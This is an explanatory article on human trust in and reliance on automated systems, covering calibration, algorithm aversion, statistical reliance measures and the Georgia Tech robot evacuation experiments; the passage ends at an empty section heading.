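# Trusting automated systems too much or too little: robot overtrust, algorithm aversion and the case for regulating on distrust

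## What it means to trust a machine too much or too little

Research on trust in automation examines how people decide whether to rely on a machine, and why they often decide badly. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, so the term covers autopilots, fire alarms and statistical formulas as well as robots. Engineers, psychologists and lawyers study the subject because trusting a machine too much or too little costs money and sometimes kills people.

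*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) cites, as an example of excessive trust, an experiment in which people in a staged emergency tended to follow a robot rather than the emergency signs, although they had seen the same robot malfunction shortly before. A forecaster trusts a machine too little if she sees a statistical model miss badly and goes back to her own judgement, although the model's errors are smaller than hers over many forecasts. Both the evacuees and the forecaster have just seen a machine fail, but the evacuees give the failure too little weight and the forecaster gives it too much.

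### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust in this sense requires both a goal and vulnerability, so someone standing on the quay has no occasion to trust a departing ship's autopilot.

Researchers disagreed about what trust is, and Lee and See sided with those who called it an attitude. The most widely used definition at the time made trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention, and some writers identified trust with the risky act itself. To sort this out, Lee and See borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs about a thing shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and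 reliance, which means acting on what the system reports or does, is the behaviour. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also change reliance without changing trust.

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. Lee and See treat it as what the automation can do. Aroyo and colleagues list broader criteria, including truthfulness and a willingness to be held accountable, which apply better to the company behind a robot than to the robot itself.

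An automated system's trustworthiness, a person's trust in it and her reliance on it are separate things. Suppose a ship's officer has an accurate navigation system but has never believed in it and steers by her own fixes. The system is trustworthy, but she neither trusts it nor relies on it. If she thinks poorly of it but company rules oblige her to follow it, she relies on it without trusting it. If she thinks well of it but takes the wheel in a crowded harbour because there is no time to set a route, she trusts it without relying on it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* both trusted and relied on a navigation system that was not trustworthy. It malfunctioned, nobody stepped in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

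We cannot tell what people think of a machine just by seeing them obey it. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot's erratic behaviour made people consider it less reliable and trustworthy but did not affect their willingness to carry out its requests, even odd ones.

### Overtrust, undertrust and distrust

Lee and See judge whether people trust a machine too much or too little by comparing their trust with the machine's real capability. They call the match between the two calibration. On a plot of trust against capability, well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust below it. A person who expects a 70 percent accurate detector to be right 95 percent of the time overtrusts it, and one who expects it to be right 50 percent of the time undertrusts it.

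Whether someone trusts a machine too much depends on how much harm its failures could do, as well as on how capable it is. Aroyo and colleagues quote a definition under which a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the chance that it will fail, the loss if it does, or both. For example, a parent who knows exactly how often a child's robotic exoskeleton malfunctions still trusts it too much if they expect a malfunction to cause a stumble when the real danger is a broken hip.

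Trust can also be right on average but wrong in its details. Lee and See define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes better machines from worse ones. Someone who trusts a 60 percent detector about as much as a 95 percent detector has poor resolution. They define specificity as whether a person trusts the right part of a system at the right moment. A driver who trusts a car's steering in fog because it steered well in sunshine lacks specificity.

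Lee and See call trust that falls short of a system's capability "distrust". But in ordinary speech and in politics, distrust means something stronger, a confident expectation that a system or its makers will fail or do harm, so "undertrust" is a better word for the shortfall. Either can occur without the other. An engineer who thinks a 99 percent reliable sensor is only 90 percent reliable undertrusts it but still trusts it a good deal. A patient who is sure that a worthless diagnostic app will mislead her distrusts it, but she does not undertrust it, because she is right.

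A lack of trust is different from distrust. Someone who has never heard of an app expects nothing from it, good or bad. A track record may be enough to win this person over, but it may do little for someone who distrusts the app's makers. Lee and See help explain why by naming three bases of trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A record of accurate results is evidence of performance, but it does not address suspicion about purpose. Lee and See cite organisational research suggesting that demonstrations of reliability may fail to build trust when people's concerns are about values.

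### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley proposed four terms for how people interact with automation, and the field still uses them. *Use* means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. *Misuse* means that they rely on it too much, which leads them to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* means that they neglect or underuse it. *Abuse* means that designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result, so the operator's job becomes whatever the machine doesn't do.

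Abuse is easy to overlook because the resulting error comes later and is made by someone else. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, and their account of alarms suggests how. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fire detector catches 99 percent of fires and sounds falsely in 1 percent of checks when there is no fire. If one check in 10,000 coincides with a real fire, the detector will give about a hundred false alarms for every true one. Staff who learn to expect a false alarm are judging the detector accurately, but they may still die in the one real fire, and whoever chose the threshold is at least partly to blame.

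*A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), defines misuse and disuse by the standard of a rational decision maker. Misuse is relying on an aid when ignoring it would bring better results, and disuse is ignoring it when relying on it would bring better results. This standard compares the machine with the human alternative, whereas calibration compares a person's trust in the machine with how reliable the machine is, so people can disuse an aid even when their trust in it is well calibrated. For example, an analyst might correctly believe that an aid is right 80 percent of the time, but believe that she is right 90 percent of the time when the true figure is 70. Her trust in the aid is perfectly calibrated, but she will disuse it because she is overconfident in herself. Something similar happened in one experiment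 that Dzindolet and colleagues report, in which nearly a quarter of participants justified their choice by writing that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves.

Overtrust is an attitude that often leads to misuse, which is a behaviour, but misuse has other causes too. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system despite contrary evidence or without checking other evidence. Dzindolet and colleagues trace the term to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who used it to describe people saving effort by relying on an automated cue instead of searching for information themselves. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines jet descending toward Cali, Colombia, typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer. The computer listed the matching beacons, with one at Bogotá at the top, and the crew selected it out of habit. The aircraft turned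 toward Bogotá and hit a mountain. The pilots could have made this mistake without overestimating the computer. Aroyo and colleagues instead describe automation bias as thinking that technology is more capable than it is, which makes it hard to distinguish from overtrust. The effort-saving definition is more useful because it identifies a cause of misuse that might remain even after people's opinions of the technology were corrected.

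Operators show *complacency* when they monitor a system less closely even though it still needs watching. Dzindolet and colleagues quote an early description of complacency as "a low index of suspicion". Aroyo and colleagues contrast it with overtrust, which they see as more active because the person credits the system with abilities it lacks.

One form of disuse is *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm that is imperfect but better than the human alternative. The forecaster who dropped her model showed it, and so, perhaps, did most of the college students in a study that Dzindolet and colleagues cite. After learning that an automated aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, 67 percent chose to ignore its decisions. People also leave good automation unused because it is tiresome to set up or because nobody has told them how good it is, and neither reason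 has to involve aversion.

### Two lines of research

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from human factors research, which studies how people work with equipment, especially in cockpits and control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised one of the field's lasting concerns, arguing that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. The usual approach left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so a person had to take over just when the process had stopped behaving normally.

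The typical user in this work is a trained operator on duty, such as a pilot or a plant controller, working with a machine that runs for hours and nearly always works. Researchers focus most on operators who fail to notice when the machine stops working. For example, pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control while it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. Researchers also recorded the opposite error, and Lee and See mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation.

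The other line of research began with Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he asked whether an expert who thinks a case over predicts better than a formula when both have the same facts about a person. He distinguished the kind of data from the way of combining them. A formula can include a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn as readily as a test score, and an expert can weigh test scores by intuition.

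In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of parole in Illinois that counted how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. This count was at least as good as the prison psychiatrists at picking out the men who would fail on parole, and it gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest comparison of statistical and expert prediction they know of. Meehl had found about 20 such comparisons by 1954, and Grove and Meehl report that the statistical method equalled or beat the expert in every one. In their own tally of 136 studies, the formula was clearly ahead in 64, the two were about level in 64, and the experts were ahead in 8. The experts had more information than the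 formula in most of these studies and never had less.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that a crude formula does well almost by definition, because experts and formulas are both scored on their average success over many cases. Suppose that 70 percent of prisoners whose files look identical on every recorded factor succeed on parole. A rule that predicts success for all of them is right 70 percent of the time. If an expert with no useful information beyond the file predicts success for a fraction *r* of them, the expected accuracy is 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*). This rises with *r*, so it is highest when the expert predicts success for everyone, as the rule does. An expert who predicts success for 70 percent of them, to match the known rate, has an expected accuracy of 58 percent. The argument assumes that the future will resemble the past.

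It also requires that the expert know nothing relevant that the file leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but this week has a broken leg. Meehl granted that anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the table, and added that one can check afterwards how often such hunches turn out right. Setting a formula aside is therefore not always algorithm aversion, since the person may know something the formula doesn't include. But the studies in Grove and Meehl's tally suggest that experts don't find enough real exceptions to make up for the cases they wrongly treat as exceptions.

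Practitioners mostly carried on as before. Some objected that statistics describe groups, while a clinician treats a unique individual. Grove and Meehl replied that a patient who asks how often a risky operation works should not be satisfied if the doctor says percentages are irrelevant because every patient is unique.

In this line of research, the typical user is a professional who judges people one at a time, such as a member of a parole board or an admissions committee. The machine is a formula or a table, often simple enough to work out by hand, and the usual error is to overrule it. Researchers in the two lines therefore tend to judge the same act differently. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot because something feels wrong is doing the job, but an admissions officer who overrules a formula for the same reason is probably making the outcome worse, judging by the record of such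 decisions. The pilot needs the autopilot to be working at that moment, whereas the formula is judged on its average over many applicants.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that calibration was devised to help operators decide when to rely on their tools, and that later studies have extended it to medical diagnosis, policing, investment and advice from large language models. They object that calibration assumes someone can tell whether the machine's output was correct. Their example is a hiker in fog who asks a decision tool for the best path. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and injures her head. Whether she trusted the tool too much has no clear answer, because distance may have been the wrong criterion and waiting for the fog to lift may have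 been better than either path. Meehl had similarly limited his own comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers, and he thought the clinician's expertise indispensable for open-ended ones.

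## Measuring whether people rely on a machine too much

To measure reliance, experimenters set questions whose answers they already know, such as whether a hotel review is genuine. They usually follow a procedure from research on human advice called the judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge and the machine as advisor. The participant answers alone, sees the machine's answer and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers on reliance, and in 20 of them participants answered before they saw any advice.

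Asking people for an answer before they see the machine's advice helps show whether the advice changed anything. Without that first answer, a doctor who had already reached the same diagnosis alone might seem to have relied on the machine. But Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, warn that people who have already worked out an answer may stick to it, so they may look less reliant than they would if they had seen the advice with the question.

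### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved the participant. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a participant guesses that a flight will be 40 minutes late, the machine predicts 60, and the participant settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. If her first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

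Whether 0.5 is too much depends on how accurate the person and the machine are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight on the machine's estimate that minimises the expected squared error is *P*² / (*P*² + *M*²), where *P* and *M* are the standard deviations of the person's and the machine's errors. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the machine's errors are typically half as large as the person's, the best weight is 0.8, and someone who moves only halfway towards the machine's estimate relies on it too little. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises to 1, because including the person's estimate no longer improves accuracy.

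### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

Yes-or-no questions leave no room for compromise, so researchers count how often people switch. Schemmer and colleagues set aside every trial in which the first answer and the advice agree, since such a trial can't show whom the participant relied on. That leaves four outcomes:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the machine |
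| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

The *over-reliance rate* is how often a participant switches answers when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. The *under-reliance rate* is how often a participant doesn't switch when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues report 1 minus the over-reliance rate as "relative self-reliance" and 1 minus the under-reliance rate as "relative AI reliance". A participant who could always tell right advice from wrong would score 1 on both.

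How often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice can each be misleading on its own. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the machine's verdict kept 72 percent of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants also kept 70 percent of their wrong answers when the advice was right, so they were mostly just sticking to their own answers. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the verdict kept 69 percent of their right answers when the advice was wrong and 61 percent of their wrong answers when it was right, so they seem to have told right advice from wrong a little better.

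Not everyone uses the same definitions. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 papers they examined counted a trial as over-reliance whenever the advice and the final answer were both wrong, even if the participant had already given that wrong answer before seeing the advice. Federico Cabitza and colleagues classify switching from a wrong answer to right advice as "beneficial over-reliance", but Schemmer and colleagues would call it correct. The definitions in the table are more useful here because they count only errors that participants could have avoided by choosing differently between their own first answer and the advice.

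### Why a high over-reliance rate can still be too low

Suppose a person and a machine each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 60, only the person is right on 10, only the machine is right on 20, and neither is right on 10. The person scores 70 alone and would score 80 by always following the machine. If she could tell exactly when to follow it, she would score 90, because she would miss only the questions that both get wrong.

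Now suppose that she can't tell good advice from bad and follows the machine in three quarters of their disagreements, picked at random. On average, she gains 15 of the 20 questions that only the machine gets right and keeps 2.5 of the 10 that only she gets right, so she scores 60 + 15 + 2.5 = 77.5. Her over-reliance rate is already high at 75 percent, but she would do better on average by raising it to 100 percent, because her expected score is 70 + 10*q* when she follows the machine in a share *q* of disagreements.

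A more accurate machine makes this clearer. Suppose it is right on 97 of the 100 questions, while the person still gets 70 right alone:

| | 80 percent accurate machine | 97 percent accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 68 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 2 |
| Only the machine right | 20 | 29 |
| Neither right | 10 | 1 |
| Score of the person alone | 70 | 70 |
| Score when following in 75 percent of disagreements at random | 77.5 | 90.25 |
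| Score when always following | 80 | 97 |
| Score with perfect discrimination | 90 | 99 |

With this machine, a person who discriminates perfectly scores only two points more than one who always follows. The random follower's over-reliance rate is still 75 percent, but she now scores 6.75 points less than if she always followed, instead of 2.5. Each time she overrules the machine, she gains a point compared with always following if she was right and loses one if the machine was. Overruling therefore raises her score only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. If she picks those cases at random, she is right in a third of them with the less accurate machine and in about 6 percent with the more accurate one.

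A measure that combines how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice has a related weakness. It can rise just because people follow more advice of every sort, provided most of the advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to a machine's advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

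### Judging the policy instead of the outcome

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance by the outcome of each case. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. The machine predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied on the machine appropriately in one case and over-relied on it in the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. They also ask whether an unsure person who is right 60 percent of the time should follow a machine that is right 99.999 percent of the time. She clearly should, even if the machine turns out to be wrong this time.

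They propose that reliance is appropriate when a person follows the machine in cases where it should be expected to do better than she would. That expectation depends on what she could have known. She may know only the machine's past record. She may recognise a kind of case that the machine handles badly, as an experienced photographer does when she overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Or she may know that the machine rarely raises a false alarm, so she can accept its positive findings and check only its negative ones.

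One wrong acceptance is therefore poor evidence of overtrust. To show that someone relied on a machine too much, we'd need evidence that she had information that should have made her doubt it, or that she followed it across many cases in which her own judgement was better. One wrong rejection is likewise poor evidence of undertrust. Schemmer and colleagues found a high under-reliance rate among their participants, but they had picked the reviews so that the machine's advice was right on only half of them. Participants who saw no explanations were right on about 55 percent on their own, so they would have done slightly worse by always following the advice.

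The harm each kind of error does also matters. With the 80 percent accurate machine, always following its advice produces 10 wrong acceptances, and never following it produces 20 wrong rejections. If a wrong acceptance does three times as much harm as a wrong rejection, always following is worse, because it does 30 units of harm while never following does 20.

A perfect reliance score doesn't mean a team does well. Fok and Weld describe two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with a machine that is right only 10 percent of the time but lets them see when it is right. Both follow it when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. With the machine, one person's accuracy rises from 80 to 82 percent and the other's from 50 to 55 percent. Fok and Weld conclude that overall performance is a better way to evaluate such teams.

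### Comparing people with a rational decision maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, calculate whether a person relies on a machine too much or too little, given what she could have known. They define her reliance level as the probability that she chooses the machine's answer when it differs from her own. They compare it with the reliance level of a rational decision maker who sees the same question and both answers, knows how often each tends to be right in such cases, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. The person over-relies if her level is higher and under-relies if it is lower.

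To find out why a person loses points, Guo and colleagues also calculate the best score anyone could get at that person's reliance level. They call the gap between the rational score and this best score *reliance loss*, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom. The gap between this best score and the person's actual score is *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the machine in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the number of points the rational decision maker gains over whichever does better alone, the person or the machine.

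The random follower of the 80 percent accurate machine scores 77.5. If the questions contain enough information to tell good advice from bad, a rational decision maker would follow the machine in 20 of the 30 disagreements, a reliance level of 67 percent, and score 90. The random follower's level is 75 percent, so she over-relies. The best score at her level is 87.5, which requires taking all 20 pieces of right advice and an average of 2.5 wrong ones. Her reliance loss is therefore 2.5 points and her discrimination loss is 10 points, or 0.25 and 1 after dividing by the 10 points available.

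Now suppose the questions contain no such information. The rational policy is to follow the machine in every disagreement, which scores 80. The same person, behaving the same way, now under-relies on the machine, and that accounts for her whole loss of 2.5 points. We can't say whether she relies on the machine too much or too little until we know what she could have worked out from the questions.

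Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had given people machine advice on multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. People with the advice did better than either people or the machine alone, but explaining the advice brought no further gain, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led to over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed the machine more often than a rational decision maker would, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept advice on. Making people more sceptical in general would probably not have helped much, but helping them spot the machine's weak answers could have.

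Another experiment used hotel reviews, and the machine was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision maker would have gained little from their answers. The third asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the machine's relied on it at closer to the rational level, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. This supports the worry that asking for a first answer changes the behaviour researchers want to measure.

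The rational score is hard to estimate when every question is different. Guo and colleagues calculated it as if the decision maker had learned from the experiment's own results, which comes close to knowing the answers in advance and sets the standard too high. Their conclusions held when they grouped similar questions to get a more modest estimate. The method has a narrower scope than weight of advice because it assumes that people pick one of two answers rather than something in between. Benk and Sokol raise the more basic objection that the method works only once someone has decided what the options are and how much each outcome is worth.

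### Why trust ratings and behaviour come apart

Asking people how much they trust a machine is much easier than measuring whether they rely on it too much. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) proposes a seven-step scale from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". It treats "moderately" and "mostly" as the desirable range and the two lowest steps as undertrust. The respondents had watched a short video about police facial recognition or a biometric payment system. But a person who mostly distrusts a facial recognition system may be right about it, and we can't tell from her answer alone. Many researchers still measure trust with a single overall rating, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes.

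Trust ratings are also a poor guide to what people do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised people's dependence on the machine. An experimenter who looked only at ratings would therefore overestimate how much greater reliability changes behaviour.

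Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators on a simulator that let them hand over any of four tasks to automation. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their rating of this system predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to hand over some tasks than others, and they accepted the system's prompts to switch on the automation more often when their workload was higher. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use.

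*Show me the evidence* (2026), however, describes a fact-checking experiment in which people who trusted the system more also followed its advice more, with a correlation of 0.425. This is a moderate link that leaves about 82 percent of the variation in following advice unexplained. It is also hard to interpret, because the reported correlations within the groups that saw different versions of the system were negative, ranging from −0.17 to −0.35. The overall correlation may reflect differences between the versions more than differences between trusting and sceptical people.

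People often use a machine for reasons unrelated to how good they think it is. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that when students compared answers from AI systems and human experts, they trusted the experts more but relied more on the AI. Their trust depended on how knowledgeable they thought a source was, while their reliance depended on social factors, which favoured the AI. Raising students' trust in the experts might therefore do little to change whom they ask.

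It also matters which behaviour researchers measure. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide for experimenters, points out that reliance may be completely passive, whereas delegating a task requires a person to trust the machine more than her own ability. An operator who never intervenes may have judged the machine reliable, or she may have stopped paying attention.

Many researchers nevertheless use behaviour as a measure of trust. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), experimenters who use the judge-advisor procedure to study trust combine self-reports with measures of behaviour. Benk and Sokol object that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two ideas are different. They make the machine more or less trustworthy and see how much people rely on it. The objection is serious because a researcher who infers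 trust from reliance can't find out whether trust causes reliance. She would also wrongly conclude that the ship's officer who follows a system only because company rules require it must trust that system.

Both rates also depend on knowing the right answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may not have one. Raees and Papangelis raise a similar problem with generative AI, because people can edit its output or use only part of it, and often can't mark it as simply right or wrong. If a chatbot's advice changes someone's mind about leaving her job, an experimenter can record the change but can't count it as over-reliance.

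## People who follow a faulty robot in an emergency

Aroyo and colleagues cite an emergency staged in a building at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Paul Robinette, a roboticist, ran it for his doctorate to find out whether people would follow a guide robot out of a fire if they had just watched it lose its way. He expected that they wouldn't, but *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues, 2016) reports that all of them followed the robot.

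### The staged fire

Robinette's team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students. Robinette's co-author Alan Wagner writes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the team found them at Georgia Tech, paid them $10 each and did not tell them to expect an emergency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers said that they were testing how well a robot could guide people, and that each volunteer would follow it to a conference room, read an article there and take a comprehension test.

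In the 2016 WUSF radio interview *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?*, Robinette described the robot as a red base on four wheels, with a sign reading "emergency guide robot" and two arms holding lighted wands. A hidden researcher steered it. In the main experiment, the robot took 13 people to the conference room efficiently. It led another 13 into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before taking them to the right one.

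Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how the researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke while the participant sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article. The smoke set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with its arms pointing towards the back of the building. There was an exit that way, but the participant had never seen it and it had no exit sign, while the doorway they had come in by was marked with exit signs.

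All 26 people who came out of the conference room and made a choice followed the robot. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 people started the main experiment, but that two never left the room and the researchers removed two others. If we count the two who stayed, 26 of 28 followed, or 93 percent.

Only half of the 26 people had seen the robot go wrong. All 13 of them followed it, but with so small a sample, the true rate of following could be as low as about 75 percent. Because everyone followed the robot, the result also can't show whether its mistake affected their trust. Seeing it get lost may have lowered people's trust from very high to fairly high without changing anyone's choice of exit.

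### A broken robot and a dark room

The team then tried worse failures on 16 more people. Five saw the robot stop on the way to the conference room and heard an experimenter say that it had broken down. Another five met an immobilised robot. During the emergency, the robot directed the last six to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way in.

Computerworld reports that all five people who had seen the robot break down followed it. When it pointed to the dark room, two people followed and two stayed beside it. Robinette gave WUSF the totals for all 42 participants: 37 followed, two stood with the robot and three went to the front door. The remaining numbers in this table come from subtracting the reported counts from those totals:

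| Condition | People | Followed | Stood by the robot | Went to the front door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good guidance | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Got lost on the way | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Declared broken | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Immobilised | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

The team later reported, in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail "followed or stood by" it, as did all 13 who had not. That total, 40 of 42 (95 percent), is one more than the 39 of 42 (93 percent) in Robinette's earlier numbers. Neither account explains the difference, which hardly matters.

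More importantly, both percentages include people who stood still. Only 37 of the 42 people (88 percent) went where the robot pointed, as did 24 of the 29 who had seen it fail (83 percent).

It is also unclear why the three people at the front door went there. Robinette told R&D World that they left by the marked emergency exit, which suggests that they judged the robot to be wrong. But he told WUSF that they went to the front door and asked the experimenter there what was going on, so they may have doubted that there was a fire more than they doubted the robot.

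Only two of six people obeyed the robot in the dark-room test, a difference that is hidden when the conditions are pooled. The only way the team found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency, according to the 2016 paper as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor. People therefore seem to have discounted a failure from a few minutes earlier but responded to one during the emergency. The sample is too small to show how strongly they responded, since two out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4 to 78 percent.

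### What happened in virtual buildings

Robinette had good reason to expect people to abandon the robot, because people in his virtual buildings often did. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to find their way out of two simulated mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. Some robots went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. Others wandered for 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit. A robot that did badly in the first maze also did badly in the second, although participants didn't know it would.

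In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. In the other, 129 people had to act as if they were in a real emergency and would "survive" only if they found the exit in time.

| | Bonus | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot for the first maze | 85 percent | 70 percent |
| Fall in use after bad guidance | 30 points | 50 points |
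| Fall in reported trust after bad guidance | 53 points | 53 points |
| Fall in use after good guidance | 17 points | 3 points |

Bad guidance damaged trust equally in both experiments, but it changed behaviour much more when people were pretending to save their lives. Many of those playing for a bonus kept using a robot they said they didn't trust, some out of curiosity and others because they thought a poor guide was better than none. It made no clear difference whether the robot had wandered or had failed to reach the exit at all.

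The declines in the table cover only people who chose the robot for the first maze. In the emergency version, 30 percent refused it from the start, and many people said they did not want to put their lives in a machine's hands. In the staged fire, nobody in the main experiment refused the robot.

The gap between the virtual and physical results is too large to be due to chance. If each person who saw a robot fail had a 50% chance of abandoning it, as in the emergency maze, the probability that all 13 would follow it would be 1 in 8,192.

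### Why a physical robot kept its followers

The difference in tasks can't explain much of the gap between the maze and physical experiments. The maze robot failed to find an exit and then offered to find another, while the physical robot failed to find a conference room, so people may have seen its mistake as irrelevant to finding an exit. But Wagner and colleagues had already tested a similar change of task in a virtual office, where a robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room and then offered to lead people out when an emergency began. Following fell sharply there too, although a well-timed apology could win people back.

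Fear is a poor explanation for why the participants followed the robot. Wagner and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions, and they speculate that adrenaline may fix people's attention on the most obvious way out. But their participants gave the staged fire low scores for realism. Several thought the danger was part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel at immediate risk. They followed the robot whether or not they found the scene realistic.

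Time pressure alone does not explain why people follow a faulty robot either. The emergency maze had a countdown in the middle of the screen, yet half of the people who had been misled by the robot chose to do without the robot's help.

A more promising explanation is that the online participants had to say whether they wanted the robot's help, while the people in the smoky hallway did not. Few people in the hallway noticed the exit sign, and most concentrated on the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede that these people may not have trusted the robot in the sense that their theory requires, because they may not have realised that they had a choice. This would also explain why more people broke away in the dark-room test, where the robot's direction was so plainly bad that it might have made them look for another. But all of these participants had walked in through the front door not long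 before, and Wagner notes that evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, so they can't have been wholly unaware of another way out.

The robot's physical presence may also have made people more likely to follow it. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues in which people were willing to throw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over a video link.

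The last explanation is that people were obeying the researchers. The team had introduced the robot, told people to follow it and put an official-looking sign on it. Georgia Tech's account suggests that the robot became an "authority figure". Someone who had heard that the robot was broken and then saw it lit up and pointing might have assumed that somebody had fixed it. The 2016 paper suggests that participants may have been polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The online participants had no researcher nearby and could decline to follow the robot without embarrassment.

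Of the participants asked afterwards, 81 percent agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this from what they had just done. Attention and the social setting fit the evidence better than fear does, but the experiments changed so many things at once that nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Later evacuation studies

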